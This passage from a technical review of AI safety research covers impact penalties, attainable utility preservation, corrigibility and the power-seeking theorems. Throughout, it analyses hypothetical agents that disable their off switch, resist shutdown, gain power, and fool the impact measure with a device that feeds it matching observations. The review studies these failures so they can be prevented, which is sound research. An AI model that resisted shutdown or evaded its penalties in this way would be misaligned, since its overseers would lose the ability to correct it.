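Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and V_i(s) = E[γ^(N_i(s))], where N_i(s) is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach the goal of task i from s. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if the task had probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. Every state is equally likely to be the future task's goal, so the designer doesn't have to predict what people will want next.

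This basic form also leads to interference, because once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer do any task that involves it. To define the problem formally, Krakovna and colleagues remove the reward for the current task, so that the agent receives only r_aux. Let W_π(s₀) be the total discounted r_aux that the agent can expect under policy π from the starting state s₀, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy π satisfies

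W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

In other words, even with no task to do, the agent would gain by departing from the default.

The smallest example has two states, which we can picture as food on a table and the same food eaten. If the agent does nothing, a diner eats the food at the next step. If the agent holds on to the plate, the food stays. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and let each state be the goal of the future task with probability 1/2. While the food is on the table, the agent gets a reward of 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.095 per step. Once the diner has eaten it, the agent gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per step. Holding the plate forever is worth 0.095/0.1 = 0.95, while doing nothing is worth 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.05/0.1 = 0.545. The agent therefore has an interference incentive, which disappears only if the future task is at least ten times as likely to need the food eaten as uneaten.

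The remedy is to give credit only for tasks that would also have been possible by default. The agent imagines a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start and is now in state s′. Both set out for the goal of the future task, and the reward comes only when both have arrived:

V_i(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))]

In the example, the reference agent can never get back to the uneaten food, so that task earns nothing after the first step. Holding the plate is now worth 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.045/0.1 = 0.50, and doing nothing is still worth 0.545.

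Krakovna and colleagues prove that this works in every deterministic environment. There, N_i(s) and N_i(s′) are fixed numbers, and the larger of the two is at least N_i(s′). Since γ is below 1, the agent's credit for a task is at most γ^(N_i(s′)), the credit it would get by following the baseline policy. Summing over all tasks and steps gives W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀) for every policy π. In the deterministic case, the auxiliary reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

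The proposition covers only an agent without a task, so it doesn't rule out offsetting by an agent that has one. An agent that takes the vase off the belt for a reward has departed from the baseline to do its task, and r_aux then gives it an incentive to return. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when the agent closes a door it had to open. To keep the agent from undoing the rescue, they suggest a task reward that it receives in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) defines the reward for a similar conveyor-belt task over the whole episode, requiring that the vase be off the belt at some point and never be broken.

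Lindner and colleagues give three reasons why rewarding the finished state isn't enough. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore other harms in the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They propose using a causal diagram instead. The agent would not be allowed to undo the consequences of reaching its goal, such as the survival of the vase, but could undo other effects, such as the open door. They don't know how to extend this to tasks without a definite goal.

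### Results for exact and approximate agents

The experiments with future tasks used Sushi, Box, two puzzles with coins, and a Vase environment without a belt, in which the vase stands on the shortest path. In the puzzles, the agent has to collect two or three coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve the boxes. The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so completing the task always requires some irreversible change. The table gives the average number per episode of interferences for Sushi and of side effects for the other environments.

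| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For keeping the starting state reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks without a baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with a baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

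The reward for keeping the starting state reachable prevents the side effect in Vase, where the agent can do its task reversibly. In Box and the coin puzzles, the agent loses this reward whatever it does, so it behaves as if the reward weren't there. Adding the baseline to the future-task reward removes the interference in Sushi without causing more side effects elsewhere.

Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight β more realistically than in the earlier experiments. They used the highest weight at which the agent still earned the full task reward or, for the approximate agents, at least 90 per cent of it. A designer could choose β this way without knowing in advance which effects are harmful.

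Scale is a bigger problem, because the exact method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three coins. The approximate agents used a small neural network to estimate how quickly they could reach any goal from any state. On the same puzzle, they still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the auxiliary reward. The exact results are averages over 10 random seeds, and the approximate results are averages over 50.

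### Environments with chance

The proof does not cover stochastic environments, where the interference incentive can return. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase with probability 0.1. Assume that there is a single future task, which needs the vase, and no discounting. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in both its own world and the reference agent's. If the two outcomes are independent, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is the agent's credit. If the agent blocks the person's way, its own vase always survives, and its credit rises to 0.9.

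To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues propose conditioning on what was going to happen in this particular case. If the person was about to knock over the vase, it should break in the reference world as well. In a simulator, using the same random seed for both worlds achieves this. Doing nothing and blocking the person then both earn 0.9, so the agent has no incentive to block the person. How to do this outside a simulator is an open question.

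Lindner and colleagues recommend the opposite approach for chaotic environments, where the actual world soon differs from any single alternative whatever the agent does, and there may be no weight on impact that is both safe and useful. They would compare probabilities averaged over everything outside the agent's control, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, but in 2021 they knew of no working version. Averaging would also miss some effects that Krakovna and colleagues want to detect. If a person would break a vase one time in ten, an agent that always stopped the person but then broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged.

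### Learning what cannot be undone

The gridworld agents learned which effects were irreversible by causing them repeatedly, with the environment reset after each episode. A robot in a real house can't learn this way that breaking a vase is irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the agent knows nothing else, no learning method can guarantee that it will choose well.

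Plaut and colleagues therefore let their agent ask a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do in the current state. The agent asks when that state is too different from those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average gap per step between the mentor's reward and the agent's approaches zero over time, as does the share of steps on which the agent asks. The proof assumes, among other things, that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to similar states. The agent never sees the reward, and the bound holds for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. It would therefore hold for one that rewarded keeping vases unbroken, so an agent with a careful mentor would eventually be nearly as careful on average.

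The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. Over T steps in a state space with n dimensions, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten dimensions and a million steps, this is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar states are, and Plaut and colleagues don't consider their algorithm ready for practical use.

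*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) estimates reversibility from the agent's own experience. It keeps a running estimate Φ of how often the agent gets back to a state within K steps of taking a given action there, and subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where λ is a weight. Unlike R, this estimate depends on what the agent usually does and not on what it could do, so an agent that rarely turns back will learn to treat walking forward as irreversible. On a grid with a cliff, the penalty alone slightly increased the number of falls per episode, from 2.21 to 2.38. When Sorstkins and colleagues instead returned the agent to its previous state after any step that looked much worse than expected, falls dropped to 0.004. Returning to the previous state is possible in a simulator, but not for a robot that has driven off a real cliff.

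An agent doesn't need an impact penalty to avoid irreversible outcomes that would ruin its own task. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) tests plans that branch on chance events. In its tasks, an agent may fall through ice or let a cube slip into a hole, after which it can't reach its goal. Trying to cross such a hazard typically fails half the time, so the agent has good reason to plan around it, but it would have no such reason if only someone else's cube could fall into the hole.

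For language-model agents that use software tools, some designers check whether an action can be undone before allowing it. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of operations that would reverse the action, and blocks the action if its reversibility score is too low. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, and have drafted labels for 536 tools. An action's name may not be enough to classify it, since in their tests reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. They also count a message sent to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because recipients may already have read it.

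Reading can also be irreversible for the reader. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built a game in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can prevent it from changing the fact it needs to change. Of five language models, one rarely read that record, and the other four read it in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. Three of those four played perfectly when reading did not lock facts in place. A reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record removed most of them.

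## Attainable utility and penalties on gaining power

Relative reachability penalizes an action only for making states harder to reach, so it does not discourage much of the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. An agent that acquires tools or money, or protects itself against shutdown, can reach more states than before.

Suppose a world has 1,000 states, one of which is "off". If the agent does nothing, someone will switch it off, and from there it can't reach any other state. If it disables the switch, it can reach the other 999 states but never the off state. The baseline is the outcome of doing nothing, and reachability doesn't depend on how long a state takes to reach. Disabling the switch puts one state out of reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 1/1,000. If the measure counted gains as well as losses, the penalty would be 1, the maximum, because each state's reachability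 would have changed by 1.

Penalizing an agent for losing access to states might even strengthen its reasons to resist shutdown. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Alexander Turner pointed out that an agent that is switched off can no longer reach any of the states it could initially reach. If the penalty compares the present with the starting state, the agent receives a penalty of 999/1,000 for being off.

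In Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables a switch. With the inaction baseline, under both attainable utility and relative reachability, the agent disabled the switch if the measure counted only losses and left it alone if the measure counted all changes.

The result depends on other details too. With the starting-state baseline, no version disabled the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The pattern also didn't appear in Safe Interruptibility, Leike and colleagues' off-switch gridworld, where an interruption traps the agent instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise inaction baseline, because their way of computing inaction rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, which this one isn't.

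### Attainable utility preservation

Designers often discover that a reward is wrong only when they see how the agent behaves. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, watch the agent, and correct the reward. A mistake in an early round matters much less if the agent can still do the right thing after the correction. Nobody knows the right reward in advance, but many goals depend on the same things. For example, spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean factory floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many other goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

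Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ in addition to the task reward R. For each of them, the *Q-value* Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could obtain under R_i if it took action a in state s and then did whatever is best for R_i. The penalty for an action is the total change in these Q-values compared with the no-op ∅:

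Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The full reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅) is everything the agent could attain after doing nothing for a step, and λ is the weight on impact. Because of the division, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same number changes nothing. The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals. It only estimates how well it could pursue them.

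Turner and colleagues reason that an agent should be penalised for becoming more able because people must remain able to correct it. A robot that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown keeps all its own options open, but nobody can correct it. A penalty on absolute changes in ability counts the robot's gain from hiding in full. It also discourages the robot from switching itself off when nobody was about to do so.

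A robot is next to an unbroken vase, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At each step while the robot is running, the auxiliary function "whole" gives a reward of 1 if the vase is whole, and the auxiliary function "broken" gives a reward of 1 if it is broken. A reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the robot does nothing for a step, it can still attain 10 under "whole". Under "broken", it can break the vase at the next step and collect reward from the step after that, which is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The scale is the sum of these values, 18.1. If the robot breaks the vase now, it gets 1 under "whole", for the present step only, and 10 × 0.9 = 9 under "broken". These values differ from the do-nothing values by 9 and 0.9, so the penalty before scaling is 9.9. Dividing by 18.1 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives 0.37.

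Now suppose someone will switch the robot off after this step unless it disables the switch. Doing nothing is worth 1 under "whole" and 0 under "broken", so the scale is 1. Disabling the switch restores the values of 10 and 8.1. The penalty is 9 + 8.1 = 17.1, which λ reduces to 11.5.

| Action | "Whole": after no-op → after action | "Broken": after no-op → after action | Deduction from reward, all changes | Deduction from reward, losses only |
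|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 10 → 1 | 8.1 → 9 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Disable the off switch | 1 → 10 | 0 → 8.1 | 11.5 | 0 |

If the task's reward is at most 1, this robot breaks the vase only when the shortcut increases its reward by more than 0.37, and it never disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is about thirty times the penalty for breaking the vase, so one penalty weight can protect both. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be zero for disabling the switch.

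Turner and colleagues prove that an agent can learn R_AUP, since the Q-values converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning, but they don't prove that the resulting behaviour is safe. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives two arguments that come closer to showing safety. The first is that an action can't change an agent's ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. This holds when the auxiliary set contains all computable utility functions, as in the idealised version, but a small sample may miss the goal that changes. The second is that the task utility has an upper bound and inaction incurs no penalty, so the agent never takes an action whose penalty exceeds the most the task could yield. An agent therefore accepts shutdown whenever it expects a large enough penalty for preventing shutdown.

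### Which parts of the design matter

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. Options uses the Box puzzle with a crate, and Offset uses the conveyor belt that carries a vase. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path. In Correction, the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off switch within two steps. In Interference, a pallet moves toward a person, and the agent can block the pallet.

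The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 for the side effect. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to fail the task. The agents used 30 auxiliary functions, each assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The standard settings were γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. All the agents except an ordinary Q-learner and a "model-free" version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment and used inaction rollouts.

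| Agent | Difference from full AUP | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | – | None |
| Standard | No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |
| Model-free AUP | Learns without a model or rollouts | Correction |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Offset |
| Decrease AUP | Counts only losses | Correction |
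| Relative reachability | Reachability, inaction baseline, counts only losses | Correction, Offset |

Decrease AUP and relative reachability fail Correction because the agent's auxiliary Q-values don't fall when it avoids shutdown. Model-free AUP fails because it looks only one step ahead, and the shutdown comes later.

The failure of starting-state AUP seems to conflict with the off-switch test of Krakovna and colleagues, in which the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline. Different penalty weights may explain the conflict. Under starting-state AUP, the agent leaves the switch alone only when the weight λ is above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues chose their weights from a range that went up to 300.

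Setting λ above 1 isn't a practical remedy, because the agent would then prefer never to reach its goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing further under any auxiliary function. The penalty therefore equals the scale, and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is 0.33 when λ = 0.67 and negative when λ is above 1.

The experiment is better evidence for the stepwise baseline and the absolute penalty than for attainable utility itself. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with those two changes. They claim AUP's advantage is that it should scale better, because relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, while AUP requires only one Q-function for each auxiliary reward.

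A few auxiliary rewards may be enough to avoid side effects. Five random functions sufficed in these gridworlds, and Turner needed only one in later work in larger environments. Turner and colleagues see the result with five as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to pursue others. They argue that otherwise it would take an enormous number of random functions to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". But each of their functions assigned a separate reward to every state of a very small world, so each was already sensitive to where the crate ended up.

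They also suggest choosing λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In Options, side effects appeared as λ became small. Armstrong and Levinstein had feared that an AI might go from useless to dangerous in a single such step, and gridworld results can't show whether a more capable agent would do so. Turner also raised a social problem in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Even with a reliable setting for impact, competing firms would be tempted to allow a little more impact than their rivals, and he expected some to go too far.

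### The agent's abilities and other people's losses

AUP measures what the agent could do, but side effects harm other people. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner on AXRP, objected that when a robot breaks his vase, he minds that he can no longer put it on his table and hardly cares what the robot could have done with it.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, partly because people's abilities are hard to define. Nobody can list the actions available to a person the way a designer can for a robot. Directly penalizing changes in what people can attain would also discourage the agent from helping anyone.

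Turner replied to Filan that the stand-in gives a lower bound on people's prospects. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they want, their prospects can't fall below what it could achieve for them. He acknowledged that the robot's ability doesn't always measure human value. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person, but this is of no use to the person.

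The lower bound also depends on people being able to redirect the robot. Turner agreed with Filan that AUP is useful only if the agent is already somewhat correctable. Otherwise, the agent keeps pursuing a flawed goal in a modest way.

An agent can harm other people without changing its own abilities. Suppose a warehouse robot sends a parcel by a cheap route, and the rough handling breaks a vase in a house that the robot will never enter or observe. In the idealised version of AUP, the auxiliary goals depend only on what the agent does and observes. The breakage doesn't change what the robot can do or observe, so the penalty is zero.

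With random rewards on complete states, as in the gridworlds, breaking the vase would change attainable utility, but only slightly in a large world. Suppose the agent can quickly reach any of n states and stay there, with γ close to 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the highest reward is n/(n + 1) on average. Breaking the vase removes half the states.

| States within reach | Average best reward, vase whole | Average best reward, vase broken | Loss from breaking the vase |
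|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9980 | 0.1% |

Shutdown removes all future reward in both cases. As the world grows, a penalty based on random goals therefore becomes less sensitive to vases but stays fully sensitive to shutdown.

Turner would accept much of this, because he thinks the purpose of AUP in the cases that matter most is to limit the agent's power. In the 2018 proposal, he suspected that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters for an advanced agent, since power helps with nearly all of them. On AXRP, he said that the greatest loss from a very powerful AI would come from it taking power away from people, not from broken vases. For a less ambitious robot, he recommended auxiliary goals of the same type as its task. For example, goals related to cleaning and stacking pallets would make a factory robot careful around pallets without a rule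 about them.

This answer is reasonable, but it narrows what AUP can be expected to prevent. Seizing resources or disabling a switch helps an agent reach its goal by increasing what it can attain, and AUP penalizes that increase. The broken vase in the distant house is a by-product that doesn't change the agent's options, so the penalty gives the agent no added reason to avoid breaking it. Choosing goals that involve vases would help, but the designer would then have to know that vases matter.

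An agent might also gain control without any change in its measured abilities. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a device that detects which goal the agent is currently maximising and shows the agent observations to match. The agent could use it to keep every auxiliary value at its default level while pursuing its main goal without restraint. Turner proposed penalising any action that doesn't bring the main goal closer than doing nothing would. This rule would penalise building the device, because its only use is to lower the penalty. He thought the rule might be too strict, and he had no proof that it would catch every such trick.

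Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains in ability can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses does. An agent that restores electricity to a building can then do many things there that it couldn't do before, and the penalty counts each auxiliary goal that has become easier, even if everyone in the building wanted the electricity restored. Turner hoped that an agent could still do narrow work under such a penalty, because improving one algorithm for the task at hand changes the agent's other abilities far less than developing a powerful general-purpose one.

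Turner became less hopeful about AUP for very capable agents. On the AXRP podcast, he said that some variants would help a lot in getting agents to accept shutdown in some settings, but that he wouldn't call a sufficiently capable AUP agent correctable. AUP does little to stop an agent from manipulating people, except where manipulation is a way to gain power. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

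### An impact penalty on beliefs

AUP can also be one part of a larger objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines five utilities in an agent meant to be *corrigible*. Here that means roughly that the agent accepts shutdown, neither prevents nor provokes it, and otherwise does its job. In the simplest setting, an assistant with incomplete information sends the human a message and makes one move. It can switch itself off, wait for the human to approve or refuse its action, or act immediately, which disables the off switch.

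The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with each weight smaller than the one before. U₁ is 1 for waiting and −1 for either other move. U₂ is meant to preserve the off switch. U₃ is 1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise. U₄ is minus an impact penalty, and U₅ is the task utility, which lies between −B and B. The impact penalty is

(1/k) · Σ_i |E_b[u_i(S)] − E_b′[u_i(S)]|

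where b is the assistant's probability distribution over possible states before its move, b′ is the distribution it predicts afterwards, and u₁, …, u_k are auxiliary functions with values between 0 and 1.

Nayebi calls this an extension of AUP to partial information, but each u_i rates the state itself, whereas AUP's Q-values measure what the agent could obtain from that state. A gain in power therefore counts as impact only if the designer builds power into the auxiliary functions. Unlike AUP's no-op, Nayebi's imaginary no-op freezes the world, so changes that would have happened anyway also count as impact, as they do with a starting-state baseline.

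The main theorem says that with suitable weights, every optimal assistant waits, tells the truth, has zero impact penalty, and only then maximises the task utility. The proof that it waits takes a few lines. At worst, waiting earns α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅. At best, acting or switching off earns −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅. Waiting is therefore always better if

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

A similar inequality ensures that honesty outweighs impact and the task. Another ensures that even the smallest possible impact outweighs the task.

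The assistant leaves the switch alone because U₁ directly rewards waiting, not because of the impact penalty. Once it waits, it can choose only its message. The proof assumes that some truthful message brings the impact penalty to zero, but an action the human approves may change the auxiliary functions regardless of the message. Under Nayebi's definition, U₂ is always zero. The switch counts as working if a refusal leads to a shutdown state, and every state that a refusal leads to is a shutdown state by definition, so the switch counts as working in every state.

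Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In Nayebi's counterexample, the task is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, but the human approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible assistant does harm. To show that expected task utility is at least zero, Nayebi assumes that the human refuses whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown has a non-negative expected value.

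Nayebi extends the result to assistants that learn their utilities imperfectly. In the one-round game, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the error. Over several rounds, the theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed

2γ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)/(1 − γ)

which is the most that later rounds could count against a safe choice now. Nayebi notes that for γ of 1/2 or more, raising α₁ can't satisfy this condition, and suggests clipping the rewards. The margin for impact is more demanding still. It is at most α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, because the three larger weights each exceed α₄. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. Without some such change, the theorem covers only agents that value the next round at less than a ninth of the present one.

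The guarantee of benefit over several rounds is weaker because it applies only if every safe round has an expected task utility of at least B. Since B is also the maximum, every safe round would have to reach it, and Nayebi's formula then allows no error.

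## Do the power-seeking theorems apply to penalised agents?

When Turner first tested AUP, he didn't know why preserving the ability to pursue random goals also prevented side effects. He said on AXRP that he began studying small decision problems to find out why, and that his findings were also relevant to instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) grew out of that work and proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

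The theorems seem to imply that an impact penalty may not stop an agent from seeking power. A penalised agent still has an objective, and if most objectives make power worth seeking, its objective may be one of them.

### Counting reward functions

The theorems are about a Markov decision process with finitely many states, in which the agent observes the full state and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as

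POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where V\*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for reward function R, and E is an average over a distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent can no longer influence the reward for its present state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

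The power-seeking theorems define "most" by taking any reward function, rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way, and comparing how many rearrangements make one option optimal with how many make another optimal.

The main theorem applies to agents that maximise average reward per step over an endless future, so only the agent's long-run behaviour matters. A *long-run pattern* is the share of time the agent spends in each state if it follows one policy forever. It might stay in one state, for example, or alternate between two. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns the agent can reach. The theorem requires that

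- D contains a copy of D′, so that swapping certain pairs of states turns D′ into part of D, and
- the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other pattern that is uniquely best for some reward function.

Then, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements make a pattern in D optimal but none in D′ as do the reverse. Being off is a single pattern, so if the agent could instead stay forever in either of two other states, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

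A companion result holds for every discount factor but requires a closer match between the options that follow two actions. On AXRP, Turner gives the example of a shopper who can ask a friend for a lift or insult the friend. The insult rules out the lift but changes nothing else, so the shopper's options after the insult match some of the options after asking.

The theorem covers where agents end up, but an agent may not collect power on the way. Turner imagines someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and could spend a step upgrading the teleporter to reach that spot too. The upgrade adds a little power, but for almost every destination it only delays the trip. The theorem does apply to the choice of action at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be common wherever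 actions are irreversible.

Under the power-seeking theorems, the more end states an agent can reach by taking one branch of a fork, the more reward functions have their best end state on that branch. A penalty on lost reachability therefore discourages losses that most reward functions already discourage. Only a penalty that also counts gains in reachability works against the tendency to seek power.

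Turner and colleagues also conclude that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it reduces the options available. The robot in the first section broke its vase because its reward was the same whether the vase was whole or broken. Most rearrangements of a reward function over complete states would make the reward depend on the vase's condition. A designer's task reward can therefore be quite unlike most reward functions, which matters for penalised agents as well.

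### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome from set A or set B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if, for every θ that leads it to A, there are n rearrangements of θ that lead it to B. The rearranged parameters must be permitted, and no two may be the same. They prove that, among the rearrangements of any θ, at least n times as many lead to B as lead to A.

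In the Pac-Man example used to illustrate the power-seeking theorems, the character can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Dying is best in two of them and reaching a piece of fruit is best in the other four, so staying alive is optimal twice as often as dying.

A procedure that always picks the same action is not retargetable, because changing the reward does not change its behaviour. A weak learner may also not be retargetable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning method DQN never left the first room under any of the rewards considered, so rearranging those rewards could not send it elsewhere. A method that can explore three more rooms will stay for a key or leave for a sword, depending on which earns more. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable,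 and therefore to produce agents that tend more strongly to seek power.

### One end state against three

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. One branch leads to a single end state, and the other lets it choose among three. Each end state gives its reward once, and the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The four end states are equally likely to give the highest reward, so the branch with three is best with probability 3/4.

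Now charge the agent a flat cost c for entering the larger branch. If the single end state pays u, the agent enters the larger branch only if one of the three rewards there exceeds u + c, which has probability 1 − (u + c)³ as long as u + c is at most 1. Averaging over u gives

P = ∫₀^(1−c) [1 − (u + c)³] du = (1 − c) − (1 − c⁴)/4

The probability falls to one half at a cost of about 0.25. With n end states in the larger branch, the formula becomes (1 − c) − (1 − cⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

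| Cost of entering the larger branch | Probability that it is best, 3 end states | Probability that it is best, 99 end states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Without a penalty, the probability approaches 1 as the larger branch grows, but a penalty of c keeps it below 1 − c, because the single end state sometimes has a reward above 1 − c and no reward in the larger branch can then make up the difference. This depends on the rewards having an upper bound. If they followed an exponential distribution, which has none, a large enough branch would overcome any fixed penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein bound the task utility for a similar reason.

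The penalty also weakens retargetability. Let c be 0.5 and let the four rewards be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The rewards differ by at most 0.3, so the agent takes the smaller branch however we rearrange them, like the procedure that always picks the same action. If one end state has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, the agent still takes the larger branch in three of the four arrangements, as it would without the penalty. A penalty of this size therefore removes the tendency to take the larger branch when the rewards are close together, but can leave it intact when they are far apart.

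The flat cost only stands in for a real penalty, which depends on the baseline. We can estimate the AUP penalty using many random auxiliary functions with rewards of the same kind. We assume no discounting, take the penalty weight λ = 0.67 from Turner's experiments, and have the agent move straight from the fork to an end state.

If doing nothing leaves the agent at the fork, it can still reach the best of the four rewards under each auxiliary function, and that reward averages 0.8. Moving to any end state lowers the average to 0.5. The penalty is 0.67 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.25 for all four end states, so it doesn't change their order. When the agent moves, the larger branch is best with probability 3/4, the same as without a penalty.

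Now suppose the single end state is "off", and someone will switch the agent off unless it leaves the fork. Doing nothing now leads to the same place as the smaller branch, so being switched off costs nothing. Each of the other three end states differs from "off" by 1/3 on average, and the average attainable reward after doing nothing is 1/2. The penalty for going to one of them is 0.67 × (1/3)/(1/2) = 0.45, and the probability that the larger branch is best falls to 0.31. (It would fall further if being off paid nothing, as in the earlier example with the vase.)

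The rewards on the four end states are the same in both cases, but the agent's preferences change with the effect of doing nothing. This makes it harder to apply general results about instrumental convergence to penalised agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyses agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes. Such an agent ranks the possible continuations of its situation in a fixed order, whatever alternatives it faces. The ranking can change for an agent with a baseline, because the value of a continuation depends partly on what would have happened otherwise.

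Including the whole history of actions and observations in the outcome could restore the fixed order, but Turner said on AXRP that instrumental convergence then disappears, at least in deterministic environments. If all utility functions over complete histories are allowed, going left is optimal for as many of them as going right.

### Why a penalised agent might still seek power

The argument that convergence applies to penalised agents has four premises:

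1. A penalised agent still maximises an objective, which is its task reward minus the penalty.
2. Most objectives make it optimal to gain power and avoid shutdown.
3. The penalised objective is probably like most objectives in this respect.
4. An agent that gains power in this sense causes the large effects that the penalty was meant to prevent.

An AUP agent is a maximiser, so the first premise holds for the designs in the last two sections. It is less certain for trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli caution that a reward used in training shapes an agent's behaviour without ensuring that the agent pursues that reward in new situations. This is little reassurance, though, because an agent that didn't learn to pursue the task reward may not have learned the penalty either.

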